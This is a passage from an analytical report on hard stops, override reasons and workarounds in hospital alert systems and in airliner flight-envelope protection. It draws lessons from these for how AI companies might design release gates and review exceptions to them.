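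The drug library lacked many of the fluids that the unit used, so staff sometimes used basic mode for that reason rather than to evade an alert. The hospital began adding the missing fluids. But basic mode also removes protection against other mistakes. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63* describes a busy health worker who seriously injured a patient by entering the wrong flow rate while working outside the drug library.

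Powers and colleagues found ten studies that reported how users responded to hard stops, and in three of them the stops were poorly accepted. In one, a hospital added a required field on the purpose of chemotherapy to its clinical note template. Staff avoided the template, and the hospital recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, doctors completed a mandatory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

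Workarounds can also become routine. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025) summarises a study of barcode checks on medicines, in which observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%). Barcode checks are not quite the same as hard stops, but the study shows how often busy staff bypass a compulsory step.

Unlike overrides, these workarounds are hard to find in the records afterwards.

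| Workaround | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| A false entry that avoids the alert | An ordinary order with no alert |
| A note written without the template | No alert and no missing answer |
| A pump restarted in basic mode | A cancelled infusion, then one with no dose check |

Workarounds can therefore make a hard stop look more effective than it is. Suppose hospital staff try to place 100 orders that the stop should prevent. In 30 cases they enter false data and no alert appears. The other 70 orders trigger the stop, and staff abandon 65 of them. The success rate in the log is 93%, but the hospital prevents only 65% of the orders. The false data also remains in the patient's record, where it can mislead the next doctor.

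Sometimes an order gets through without the required approval. In the two-hospital study of *C. difficile* tests, staff completed 19 tests this way, and the study's chart of inappropriate tests leaves them out. An auditor who counted only approved exceptions would also miss them.

### What the better hard stops had in common

Many of the successful hard stops applied a narrow rule that a computer could check, such as whether the patient had already had the same test that day. Such a rule can still cover many items, and Cleveland applied this one to nearly 1,300 tests. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, recommends a similarly specific stop, which blocks every daily oral order for the drug methotrexate until someone confirms a suitable cancer diagnosis. Daily doses can treat cancer, but patients with other conditions usually take the drug weekly, and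 taking it daily by mistake can kill them. A narrow rule makes a hard stop easier to get right but isn't enough by itself, since the Philadelphia alert covered just two drugs and still delayed necessary treatment.

The evidence that false alarms should be rare is somewhat better. Cleveland's doctors seldom asked for an exception, and most of the Cincinnati alerts that researchers checked were justified. But a low exception rate can also mean that people give up on orders they should have pursued. The Philadelphia clinicians seldom used the pneumonia exception, yet some patients went without drugs they needed.

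Several hospitals also made it easy to reach someone who could lift the block. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes an alert at five Michigan hospitals that gave the reason for the block and whom to contact. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe a Massachusetts hospital whose alert linked to a chat group where the doctors in charge of infection prevention answered requests. The alert was active only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so the hospital went without the block for 118 of the 168 hours in a week.

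A quick route around a block makes sense, but the direct evidence for it is weak because none of these studies compared quick and slow routes. Clinicians in Philadelphia could phone the pharmacy, but four patients still had their treatment disrupted. A phone number helps only if clinicians know they may use it for the case in front of them and somebody answers in time.

Staff involvement may matter too. In the review by Powers and colleagues, the studies that reported better acceptance credited it to consulting users, testing several versions and responding quickly to complaints. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) similarly recommends including doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to reduce workarounds. But the studies' explanations often came from the people who had designed the alerts, and none of the studies tested the same alert with and without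 consultation.

The harm from delay may explain more of the difference between Cleveland and Philadelphia than any of these features. A doctor who couldn't repeat a blood test still had the earlier result, but a patient who couldn't get an antibiotic or warfarin went untreated. Two hospital groups are too few to prove this, and they differed in other ways. Still, where a block can delay urgent treatment, hospitals have good reason to check for harm every month, as the Philadelphia investigators did. Without those checks, the investigators would have reported a fourfold improvement in prescribing and missed the four patients whose treatment the alert disrupted.

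## Whether having to write down a reason improves override decisions

A hospital that wants something stronger than a dismissible warning but weaker than a hard stop can require staff to give a reason before they go ahead. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list several benefits hospitals hope for. A recorded reason can show in a malpractice case that the doctor knew of the danger, save the pharmacist a phone call, and help the hospital find warnings that need fixing. A doctor who has to justify an override may also reconsider and change the order. Only this last effect improves the override decision itself, and it depends on doctors giving the reason some thought.

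### What clinicians enter

Wright and colleagues collected a year of drug-interaction warnings from ten American healthcare organisations. In 2016, clinicians there overrode 2.8 million warnings and chose a reason from the software's menu for 71% of them. Two organisations required a reason, and at the other eight, clinicians gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides.

Three kinds of reason made up 78% of the total: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. These can be excellent reasons, but they would fit almost any override. Another 84,911 reasons, about 4%, had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". The true share of careless answers is probably higher, because a plausible reason picked at random looks the same as a considered one. One organisation supplied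 two-thirds of all the reasons, so the totals largely reflect its menu of reasons and its clinicians' habits.

Reasons were even less informative at two hospitals in Riyadh, where clinicians overrode 4.2 million warnings of all kinds over two and a half years (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). The software made them choose a reason from a menu, but 38% of the time they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected". Another 60% of the time, they chose an option that recorded only that a physician had approved, reviewed, addressed or judged the matter. About 98% of the entries therefore contained no information about the patient. Clinicians could also type an explanation, but 68% of the 13,461 entries they typed were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

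Yet most of these decisions seem to have been sound. Two assessors checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. An empty reason is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision, but it isn't evidence of a good one either, since the assessors approved only 43% of overrides in the category "new drug allergy".

Some override reasons are factual claims that a reviewer can check. In the intensive care units of a major academic hospital in 2016, staff dismissed 93 dose, allergy and interaction warnings as inaccurate. Two reviewers judged 61 of these overrides (66%) appropriate: 40 of the 48 for allergy warnings, 21 of the 30 for dose warnings and none of the 15 for interaction warnings. Switching off every warning that staff called inaccurate would therefore have removed some that mattered.

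Other reasons are promises to act later. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the study of American primary care, prescribers said they would monitor the patient in 44% of the 496 overrides and adjust the dose in another 17%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which covers 6,551 overrides at another hospital, the figures were 33% and 27%. These counts do not show how many clinicians kept their promise. Wright and colleagues point out that choosing "will monitor" usually only logs an intention, and the clinician must then remember to order the blood test separately. Some clinicians also chose "defer to pharmacist", but the software did not necessarily tell the pharmacist, so each could believe the other was dealing with the danger.

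### How the menu shapes the answer

The menus that Wright and colleagues collected offered from 3 to 100 reasons. The most popular kind of reason, a promise to monitor or take precautions, was available at only five of the ten organisations. At the other five, clinicians who planned to do this had to choose something else. Many organisations used one menu for every type of drug warning, some because their software required it.

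When different kinds of warning share one menu of override reasons, the recorded reason may not fit the warning. At the Birmingham hospital, Masud and colleagues found that the most common reason for overriding an allergy warning was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43%), which describes a different kind of warning. The next most common was "Chart Review: No Action" (29%).

Even a menu written for one warning can fail to capture why people override it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a reminder about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Apart from "other", each override reason on its menu was a promise to take a later step, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart. Clinicians chose one of these promises for 89% of their 742 overrides. But some also typed comments, often giving reasons the menu didn't include: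 the patient could not tolerate the drug, another doctor was responsible, or the clinician disagreed with the advice.

Wright and colleagues recommend a short list of reasons that fit the particular drugs. A short list may make answers more accurate, but it does not guarantee that people will answer. Two organisations in their study each offered three reasons, and clinicians gave a reason for 8% of overrides at one and 82% at the other. Adding an "other" option helps only if people explain what they mean. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers chose "other" 98 times and explained why only 18 times. If an AI company put "benefits outweigh risks" on its exception form, people would probably choose it often.

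### A trial in which colleagues could read the reason

Written reasons did change decisions in a randomised trial by Meeker and colleagues, published in 2016. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes the trial, which involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for adults with flu, acute bronchitis and other respiratory infections that did not call for them. For 18 months, clinicians worked with one or more of three interventions, or with none:

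- **Written justification.** When a clinician ordered an antibiotic, the software showed the guidelines and asked for a reason, which colleagues could read in the patient's record.
- **Suggested alternatives.** The software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Peer comparison.** A monthly email compared the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

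All the clinicians also received training on the guidelines, and inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, reports that the drop was 7.0 percentage points larger with written justification than in the control group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Peer comparison also did significantly better than no intervention, but suggested alternatives did not.

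The researchers then removed the interventions and followed the clinicians for another year.

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing at the start of the year | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The justification group's lead over the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant, while the peer comparison group kept a significant lead. The researchers suggested that clinicians noticed when the justification prompts disappeared, whereas the peer comparison emails might have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. The effect of peer comparison can also fade. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, which covered 29 practices, the prescribing rate fell from 35.2%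 to 23.0% during a programme of training and feedback, then rose to 28.9% after the feedback stopped.

This fading matters less for a release gate, because the gate would keep requiring reasons. The rebound also strengthens the case that the prompt caused the improvement, because if training alone had caused it, the habits should have lasted after the prompt disappeared.

An earlier pilot of the same interventions was inconclusive. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, but that no single intervention had a significant effect. The review gives an odds ratio of 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot does not rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Clinicians in both studies had volunteered or agreed to take part and knew researchers were watching,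 which may explain why even the control group improved.

The main trial also counted only prescriptions for illnesses where antibiotics were inappropriate, so discouraging every prescription would have looked like success. In the release model, requiring reasons could lower *a*, the share of harmful models that reviewers release, just by making every override more trouble. If *b*, the share of safe models they release, fell in the same proportion, *b*/*a* would not change and the reviewers would be no better at telling harmful models from safe ones. The trial shows that requiring a written reason can deter decisions that are nearly always wrong, but whether to override a failed release gate is harder to judge, because the model may well be safe.

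### Why the antibiotic notes may have worked better

The trial differed from ordinary drug warnings in several ways, so it cannot show which difference mattered. One difference was that clinicians had to explain themselves far less often. During the follow-up year they saw 7,489 patients with the relevant infections, or about 30 each if all 248 clinicians were still taking part, and most of those patients did not get an antibiotic. In the Riyadh hospitals, the software produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Release committees, which have time to think about each decision, are much closer to the antibiotic trial in this respect.

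Another difference was that colleagues could read the antibiotic notes. Often nobody reads the reasons clinicians give for overriding drug warnings. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in one year, but Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why do users override alerts?* that hospitals do not usually consider such comments when they revise their alerts. Clinicians have little reason to write a good explanation if it will change nothing. One of the Boston clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted the software to stop showing the sepsis warning when a patient's notes already explained a low blood pressure.

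Experiments on accountability suggest that what the writer knows about the reader also matters. In their review of this research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think harder when they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, described in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, people who had to explain their views to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative moved their stated position towards that person's, but did not think in more complex ways. People who did not know the listener's views kept their position and thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections.

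Tetlock's explanation is that agreeing with the audience takes less effort than weighing the evidence, but people can agree with an audience only if they know what it wants. Staff who write the case for an exception at OpenAI or Anthropic can usually guess which answer would be welcome, because the chief executive makes or shares in the final decision. A reader from outside the company may be harder to predict, though one with a long record of opposing releases would be just as easy to predict as the chief executive.

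The timing of the request also matters. In an experiment with evidence from a murder trial, accountability made people less likely to fit the evidence to an early theory, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would be accountable. If a company asks for a reason after its executives have settled on a launch date, they are more likely to defend the decision than to reconsider it.

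Having to sign a reason may make people more modest. *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* found that people who expect to be identified and evaluated rate themselves less generously, because they pay more attention to their own weaknesses. The experiment tested people's opinions of themselves, so it only loosely supports putting names on release decisions, though it fits the general finding that being identifiable affects how people present a judgement.

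Evidence from working managers is less encouraging. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information their own part of the agency would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. A release meeting has similar factions, with product managers answering to customers and safety staff answering to colleagues who expect caution. If each group writes for its own side, both may record good arguments without carefully judging the decision.

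The National Academies, writing about accountability for US intelligence analysts, distinguish between changing what analysts say they think and changing how they think. Reviewers can't tell the two apart from a log of reasons, since a better-argued entry may only show that the writer has learned what reviewers like. One researcher in the field, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, says that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". That is a reason to doubt that a mandatory text box will help by itself, but it isn't evidence against the narrower arrangement in which people know beforehand that an informed reader, whose views they don't know, will question them.

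### Using language models to read the reasons

Hospitals have left most override comments unread because there are too many. Language models can do much of that reading. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt, and two physicians summarised the same comments. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4 and the physicians both scored 4.5 for accuracy, but GPT-4 scored higher for completeness, at 3.4 compared with 2.7. The experts found no invented content.

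Written override reasons can help a hospital repair its alerts, even if writing them does not improve the override decisions. In one case Liu and colleagues describe, emergency staff kept dismissing a suggestion to give insulin with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers found a logical error that made the alert miss some earlier doses. In another project, a simple statistical classifier picked out important comments, and researchers used them to find faults in 26% of the alert rules.

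*Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* (Jeong, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-5 and a human coder sorted comments into themes. Staff at Stanford Hospital had written 778 comments in response to an alert about patients who might be getting worse. The researchers discarded 153 as uninformative, and a few more that explained neither why the patient was deteriorating nor what staff had done. GPT-5 and the human coder agreed on 82% of the comments about causes and 83% of those about staff actions, with Cohen's kappas of 0.76 and 0.78.

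The researchers got these scores after improving the prompt and then discussing disagreements on a fifth of the comments with GPT-5. The model then sorted the full set, including that fifth. With a basic prompt, it had agreed with the human on 48% of a sample of the comments about staff actions. It also did much worse when the researchers uploaded a spreadsheet instead of pasting in the text. Today's best models are well ahead of GPT-5, so they could probably sort the comments more accurately and with less help.

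But sorting a reason is easier than grading it. A model can put "patient tolerated this before" in the right category without checking whether it is true. To check it, the model would need the patient's records. Experts would also have to grade a sample of the same reasons to measure how often the model was right. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues tested whether a model can grade reasons.

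Even an accurate grader would raise many false alarms if bad reasons were rare. Suppose 5% of reasons are unsound, and a model correctly classifies 83% of both sound and unsound ones. Of every 1,000 reasons, it would flag about 42 unsound ones and 162 sound ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The model might still be useful for an AI company's automated checks and agent permissions, where people could review 204 flagged reasons but not all 1,000. A company with only a few release exceptions a year should have people read every reason.

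*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to train medical AI, since earlier work has only audited overrides or tried to suppress them. The proposal makes sense where an override reflects a considered preference, but a system trained on the Riyadh records would learn mostly that physicians approve their own decisions. Language models also make reasons easier to fake, because anyone can use one to produce a fluent justification in seconds. A long, well-organised entry is therefore weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be.

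### What would settle the question for release decisions

Existing trials of written justifications cover frequent decisions with modest stakes. Even in hospitals, the evidence for requiring a reason to override a severe warning comes from single-site studies, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review. AI companies cannot run a useful trial on their own releases because too few of their models fail a gate.

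The release model does give a size of effect to look for. In the earlier high-stakes example, where reviewers released 90% of safe models and 20% of harmful ones, overrides would become worthwhile only if reviewers released fewer than about 8% of harmful models. Requiring reasons would therefore have to prevent well over half of the harmful releases without reducing the share of safe models released. If it also cut that share to 60%, the limit for harmful models would fall to about 5%.

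Researchers could look for an effect of that size in an exercise with known answers. They would give experienced reviewers files on models that had failed a test, including some that engineers had deliberately made dangerous, and randomly assign the reviewers to decide without giving a reason, to choose a reason from a menu, or to write a signed reason for a reader whose views they didn't know. To detect a fall from 20% to 8% with 80% power at a 5% significance level, each group would need about 130 independent decisions on harmful models. Each would also need enough decisions on safe models to show whether reviewers had become more discerning or just more reluctant to override.

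An exercise can't reproduce the pressure of the week when a rival launches, when a written reason might matter most or be least honest. Studying decisions made under that pressure would require several companies to let outside experts grade real exceptions against criteria fixed in advance, before anyone knew how the releases turned out. The experts should see the evidence before the company's stated reason, so that a persuasive explanation doesn't influence their judgement. They could also check whether the company did the monitoring it promised, which the hospital studies of "will monitor" did not establish.

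## Hard and soft limits in airliner flight controls

Airbus and Boeing faced the same dangers but built opposite kinds of protection into their airliners, which allows a comparison that hospitals rarely offer. Both sell *fly-by-wire* aircraft, in which computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The computers can therefore resist a command that would take the aircraft outside its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. Engineers call this *envelope protection*.

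In normal operation, Airbus's limits are hard. A pilot who holds the stick fully back gets the most the software allows. On the Boeing 777, warnings sound and the controls get heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the limit.

### What the software limits

*Angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Raising it increases lift until the airflow breaks away from the wing, which then *stalls* and loses much of its lift. *Load factor* is lift divided by weight, measured in g. It is 1 g in steady level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up or turns, which puts more strain on the structure.

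| | Airbus, normal operation | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Full back stick holds the maximum, just short of a stall | The control column grows heavier and warnings sound, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Bank (sideways tilt) | No more than 67 degrees | The wheel grows much heavier past a preset angle, but still turns |
| Load factor | Between −1 g and 2.5 g | No limit and no specific warning at 2.5 g |

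The bank limit of 67 degrees roughly matches the load limit of 2.5 g. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, or about 2.6 g at 67 degrees, so an aircraft limited to 2.5 g could not hold its height in a steeper turn anyway. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380 also describe pitch limits of 30 degrees nose up and 15 degrees nose down.

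Test pilots raise the angle of attack until the aircraft shakes enough to deter a crew. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) explains that this happens at smaller angles as the aircraft gets closer to the speed of sound. The software therefore lowers the angle-of-attack limit as speed rises, which caused trouble over Spain in 2014.

*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) distinguishes envelope *protection*, which deters a pilot from exceeding a limit, from envelope *limiting*, which prevents it. Boeing's engineers wanted only protection, and chose their softer design on that principle.

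### How a crew can lift Airbus's limits

Airbus calls its sets of control rules *laws*. Normal law includes every protection and, according to Airbus, survives any single system failure. After some combinations of failures, the computers switch to alternate law, which has fewer protections. *A fly-by-wire future?*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, explains that an A320 in alternate law can stall. Direct law, the next step down, has no envelope protection. Airbus has been extending the protections available in alternate law across its fleet since 2020.

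A crew can force this change by switching off the units that supply air data to the computers. This is slow and takes some knowledge of the system, because the cockpit has no single switch for it. On the 777, by contrast, a pilot can lift a guard on the overhead panel and disconnect the flight computers. The crew can eventually remove Airbus's limit, so it is not quite a hard block in the sense used for release gates.

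The possibility of losing protection also changes what a warning means. Normal law prevents stalls, so a stall warning probably indicates that the aircraft has switched to a law that doesn't. Airbus' *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023) instructs crews to pull fully back "without any limitation" when they suddenly need to climb or turn hard, but to start the stall recovery procedure immediately if a stall warning sounds. Crews therefore have to know which law is in force, because pulling back to avoid a mountain is the wrong response to a stall.

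### Airbus's argument

Airbus argues that hard limits let ordinary pilots use more of an aircraft's performance, because a pilot who can't stall or overstress it can immediately pull back as hard as possible. In an older aircraft, the pilot must raise the nose at a measured rate and then hold the aircraft at the edge of a stall by feel. In 1995, an American Airlines jet with conventional controls flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The accident report estimated that the jet could have been 300 feet above the point of impact if the pilots had flown perfectly at that edge.

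John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Aviation Today that the company had started from the two main causes of fatal accidents, flying into terrain and losing control. Airline pilots rarely feel more than 1.25 g, so Lauber saw little sense in letting them reach unfamiliar loads in an emergency. Airbus also studied past accidents and told the FAA that pilots rarely, if ever, exceeded the load limit to avoid collisions, and that its other protections would have prevented most of the upsets in which pilots did exceed it.

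### The pilots' union's argument

Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot, chaired the US Air Line Pilots Association committee that examined both designs. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999), Rogers accepts that protections have tended to reduce accidents but objects to making them impossible for pilots to override. Rogers argues that designers can't foresee every situation, so a system that prevents pilot error may substitute designer error, and that the pilot is legally responsible for the flight.

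Rogers's best example is a Lufthansa A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. The software locked the thrust reversers and the wing panels that help slow the aircraft until it detected weight on the wheels, so that pilots could not deploy them in the air. The aircraft skimmed along a film of water with too little weight on its wheels, so the software kept treating it as airborne. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. FlightGlobal reports that the high landing speed and a tailwind contributed, but that investigators thought the accident probably would not have happened without the delay in deploying the reversers and panels. The sensors were working properly, but the rule was wrong for that landing and the pilots could not override it.

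This was a lock on the brakes rather than envelope protection, but the same reasoning applies to the 2.5 g limit. The structure must withstand 50% more than that, or about 3.8 g. If an aircraft is diving towards the ground, Rogers would rather let the pilot exceed the limit and risk bending the aircraft than enforce the limit and guarantee a crash.

Some geometry shows how much the extra load could achieve. If an aircraft diving at angle γ pulls up with constant speed *V* and load factor *n*, the height it loses before levelling off is

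*h* = (*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, a 2.5 g pull loses about 1,800 feet and a 3.75 g pull about 1,000. The difference of 800 feet could easily decide whether the aircraft survives, though only in a steep, fast dive, which the other protections are there to prevent.

Rogers also notes that the fixed limit does not vary with weight. The wings of an A320 carry about the same load at 3.3 g when it weighs 130,000 pounds as they do at 2.5 g when it weighs 169,750. This calculation goes beyond what engineers have verified, because no rule requires them to show that the lighter aircraft can withstand more than 2.5 g. But adjusting the limit for weight could give the pilot some of the missing performance without an override.

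### What the tests found

In 1999 Rogers's team flew an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 through simulated escapes from terrain. When pilots made a fixed control movement, neither design had a clear advantage. When they aimed for a particular climb, they reached it faster and more consistently in the Airbus. The team still preferred Boeing's soft limits, but called this a subjective judgement based on situations designers might not foresee.

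A member of the team who later worked for Airbus gave more detail in a talk, *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (Flight Test Safety Committee, 2022). With full back stick, the A330 spent 5.3 seconds below its starting height. With the gentler pull that airlines taught for older aircraft, it spent 7.8 seconds there. When the gently flown aircraft regained its starting height, the one flown with full back stick was 115 feet higher.

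No US airline flying these Airbuses taught the full-stick escape when Rogers's team ran the tests, because none considered it prudent. Their pilots had the restrictions of a hard limit without its main benefit, the freedom to pull as hard as they liked.

The team's simulator trials were about a different limit, the cap some airlines set on engine thrust, below what the engine can produce, partly to save fuel and prolong engine life. The pilots flew into *wind shear*, a sudden change in wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground, and compared how much height they lost with a weaker and a stronger engine setting.

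| Simulated flight | Average height lost, lower thrust | Average height lost, higher thrust |
|---|---|---|
| A320 take-off, wind shear at about 550 feet | 495 feet | 395 feet |
| A320 take-off, wind shear at about 55 feet | 185 feet | 120 feet |
| 777 take-off | 380 feet | 200 feet |
| 777 approach | 233 feet | 185 feet |

These results support giving pilots full thrust in an emergency. They don't bear on the angle-of-attack or load limits, and both manufacturers' aircraft had the thrust caps. They do show that a limit can stay in place when the reason for it is no longer good enough, as when a thrust cap that sensibly saves engine wear on an ordinary day still applies while the aircraft is sinking towards the runway.

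Rogers proposed, as a compromise, a hard limit with an override button that would allow an extra half g on the first press and another half g on the second. Lauber replied that the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use the button. Rogers's tests didn't include such a button, so they don't resolve these objections.

### When the limit worked as designed

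Pilots who favor soft limits usually cite China Airlines flight 006, although its Boeing 747 had no hard limits. In February 1985, one of its engines lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further, and when it disconnected, the aircraft rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 in about two minutes. The crew recovered at around 5 g, which tore away large parts of the tail. They landed in San Francisco.

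The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments. The recovery shows that an aircraft can survive twice its design load, but not that the crew needed that much load to pull out of the dive. Lauber argued that an Airbus would have avoided the dive because its autopilot would have descended to maintain speed. That is plausible but can't be tested.

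In July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that the aircraft was slowing down, and its angle-of-attack protection, a hard limit, activated. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), records no damage. A soft limit might have alerted the crew just as well, but the hard limit did not depend on their reaction.

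US Airways flight 1549 is good evidence for stall protection, but only weak evidence about exactly where to set the limit. In January 2009 birds disabled both engines of the A320 soon after take-off from New York, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people survived. The NTSB credited him with starting the auxiliary power unit early, which kept the aircraft in normal law and so protected it from a stall. In the last seconds he pulled the stick fully back, but the software, which also damps oscillations near the limit, raised the nose less than he commanded. Raising it a little more might have softened the impact or brought the aircraft closer to a stall just above the water.

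A limit that keeps an aircraft from stalling may not keep it from crashing. In June 1988 an A320 made a very low, slow pass at an air show near Mulhouse, France, and its crew applied full power too late to clear the trees. Three people died. FlightGlobal reports that investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft in that crash or in a second fatal A320 crash, at Bangalore in 1990, but concluded that both crews had an incomplete understanding of what the aircraft would do for them. The article compares the effect of Airbus's early publicity on crews to that of calling the *Titanic* unsinkable.

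### When false data triggered the protection

Hard limits are most dangerous when the computers have the wrong information. On Qantas flight 72, in October 2008, one of the three units supplying air data to an Airbus A330 began sending brief, false spikes in angle of attack. The software was supposed to filter out such spikes, but it could not handle two that came 1.2 seconds apart. It twice pushed the nose down at cruising altitude, and at first the aircraft did not respond when the captain pulled back on the sidestick. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted 119 injured people, many of whom were not wearing seat belts.

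The bureau found no other case of this fault in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, but the designers had missed it for years, and the crew had no procedure for it.

The upset near Bilbao on 5 November 2014 lasted longer. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that, on a Lufthansa flight carrying 109 passengers, one angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after take-off and a second stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later. These values were normal for a climb, so nothing happened at first, but the software lowered the angle-of-attack limit as the aircraft sped up. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), an order from Europe's aviation safety regulator, confirms that the two blocked sensors triggered the protection as the Mach number increased.

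The computers took the aircraft to be close to a stall and put the nose down. It lost 4,000 feet, and according to the German investigators' interim report, the crew took about a minute to stop the descent (BFU is the agency's German abbreviation). They then had to keep pulling back to stay level. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014, loss of 4000 feet* describes how they exchanged messages with maintenance staff on the ground. The crew first switched off the one air data unit whose sensor was working, which achieved nothing. Twelve minutes later, the ground staff identified the frozen sensors and suggested switching off two units, or perhaps just one. The crew switched off one, the aircraft dropped into alternate law, and they no longer had to hold the nose up. (A summary of BFU (2015) puts the number of units at two.)

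The slow process for getting out of the hard limit worked here because the aircraft was high and the crew could hold it level in the meantime. If the aircraft had been at 2,000 feet, the same 4,000-foot descent would have caused a crash before anyone on the ground had read the data.

Having three sensors did not prevent this because two of them were wrong at the same time. Flight computers commonly compare several readings and reject the odd one out. Bartley describes how the 777 uses the middle of three altitude readings, which protects against any single fault. But redundancy protects an aircraft only to the extent that the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two of the three will fail on the same flight about once in 33 million flights. If one failure in ten has a cause, such as ice, that also disables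 a second sensor, this will happen about once in 33,000 flights.

### An override the crew did not know how to use

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also began with false angle-of-attack data, but the system involved was not a hard limit. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it would start again a few seconds later. To stop it altogether, they could cut off the tail's electric motor.

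On 29 October 2018 a badly calibrated sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. Indonesian investigators found that a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, cut off the motor and landed safely. The override could work, but only if the crew recognised the problem in time.

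The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board, did use the cut-off switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the wheel that adjusts it by hand. They restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. After the crashes, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how far and how often it could act.

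These accidents show that having an override is not always enough to keep a system safe. The Lufthansa crew had a more restrictive system than the MAX crews and a more obscure way to override it, but they had much more time, as well as altitude and help from the ground.

### When the protection disappeared

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330 crossing the Atlantic. The computers lost reliable airspeed for about a minute and switched to a control mode called alternate law, which on that aircraft had no angle-of-attack protection. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It fell to the ocean with the stick held back for much of the descent, killing all 228 people on board.

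The BEA found that a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the crew identifying the stall. They may have believed the aircraft could not stall, which is true in normal law, but the recordings can't show what they believed. Confusing displays and poor training in manual flying at high altitude also contributed. The accident shows how important it is for a crew to know whether a limit is in force. Keeping the protection might not have been safer, because the computers no longer had trustworthy speeds.

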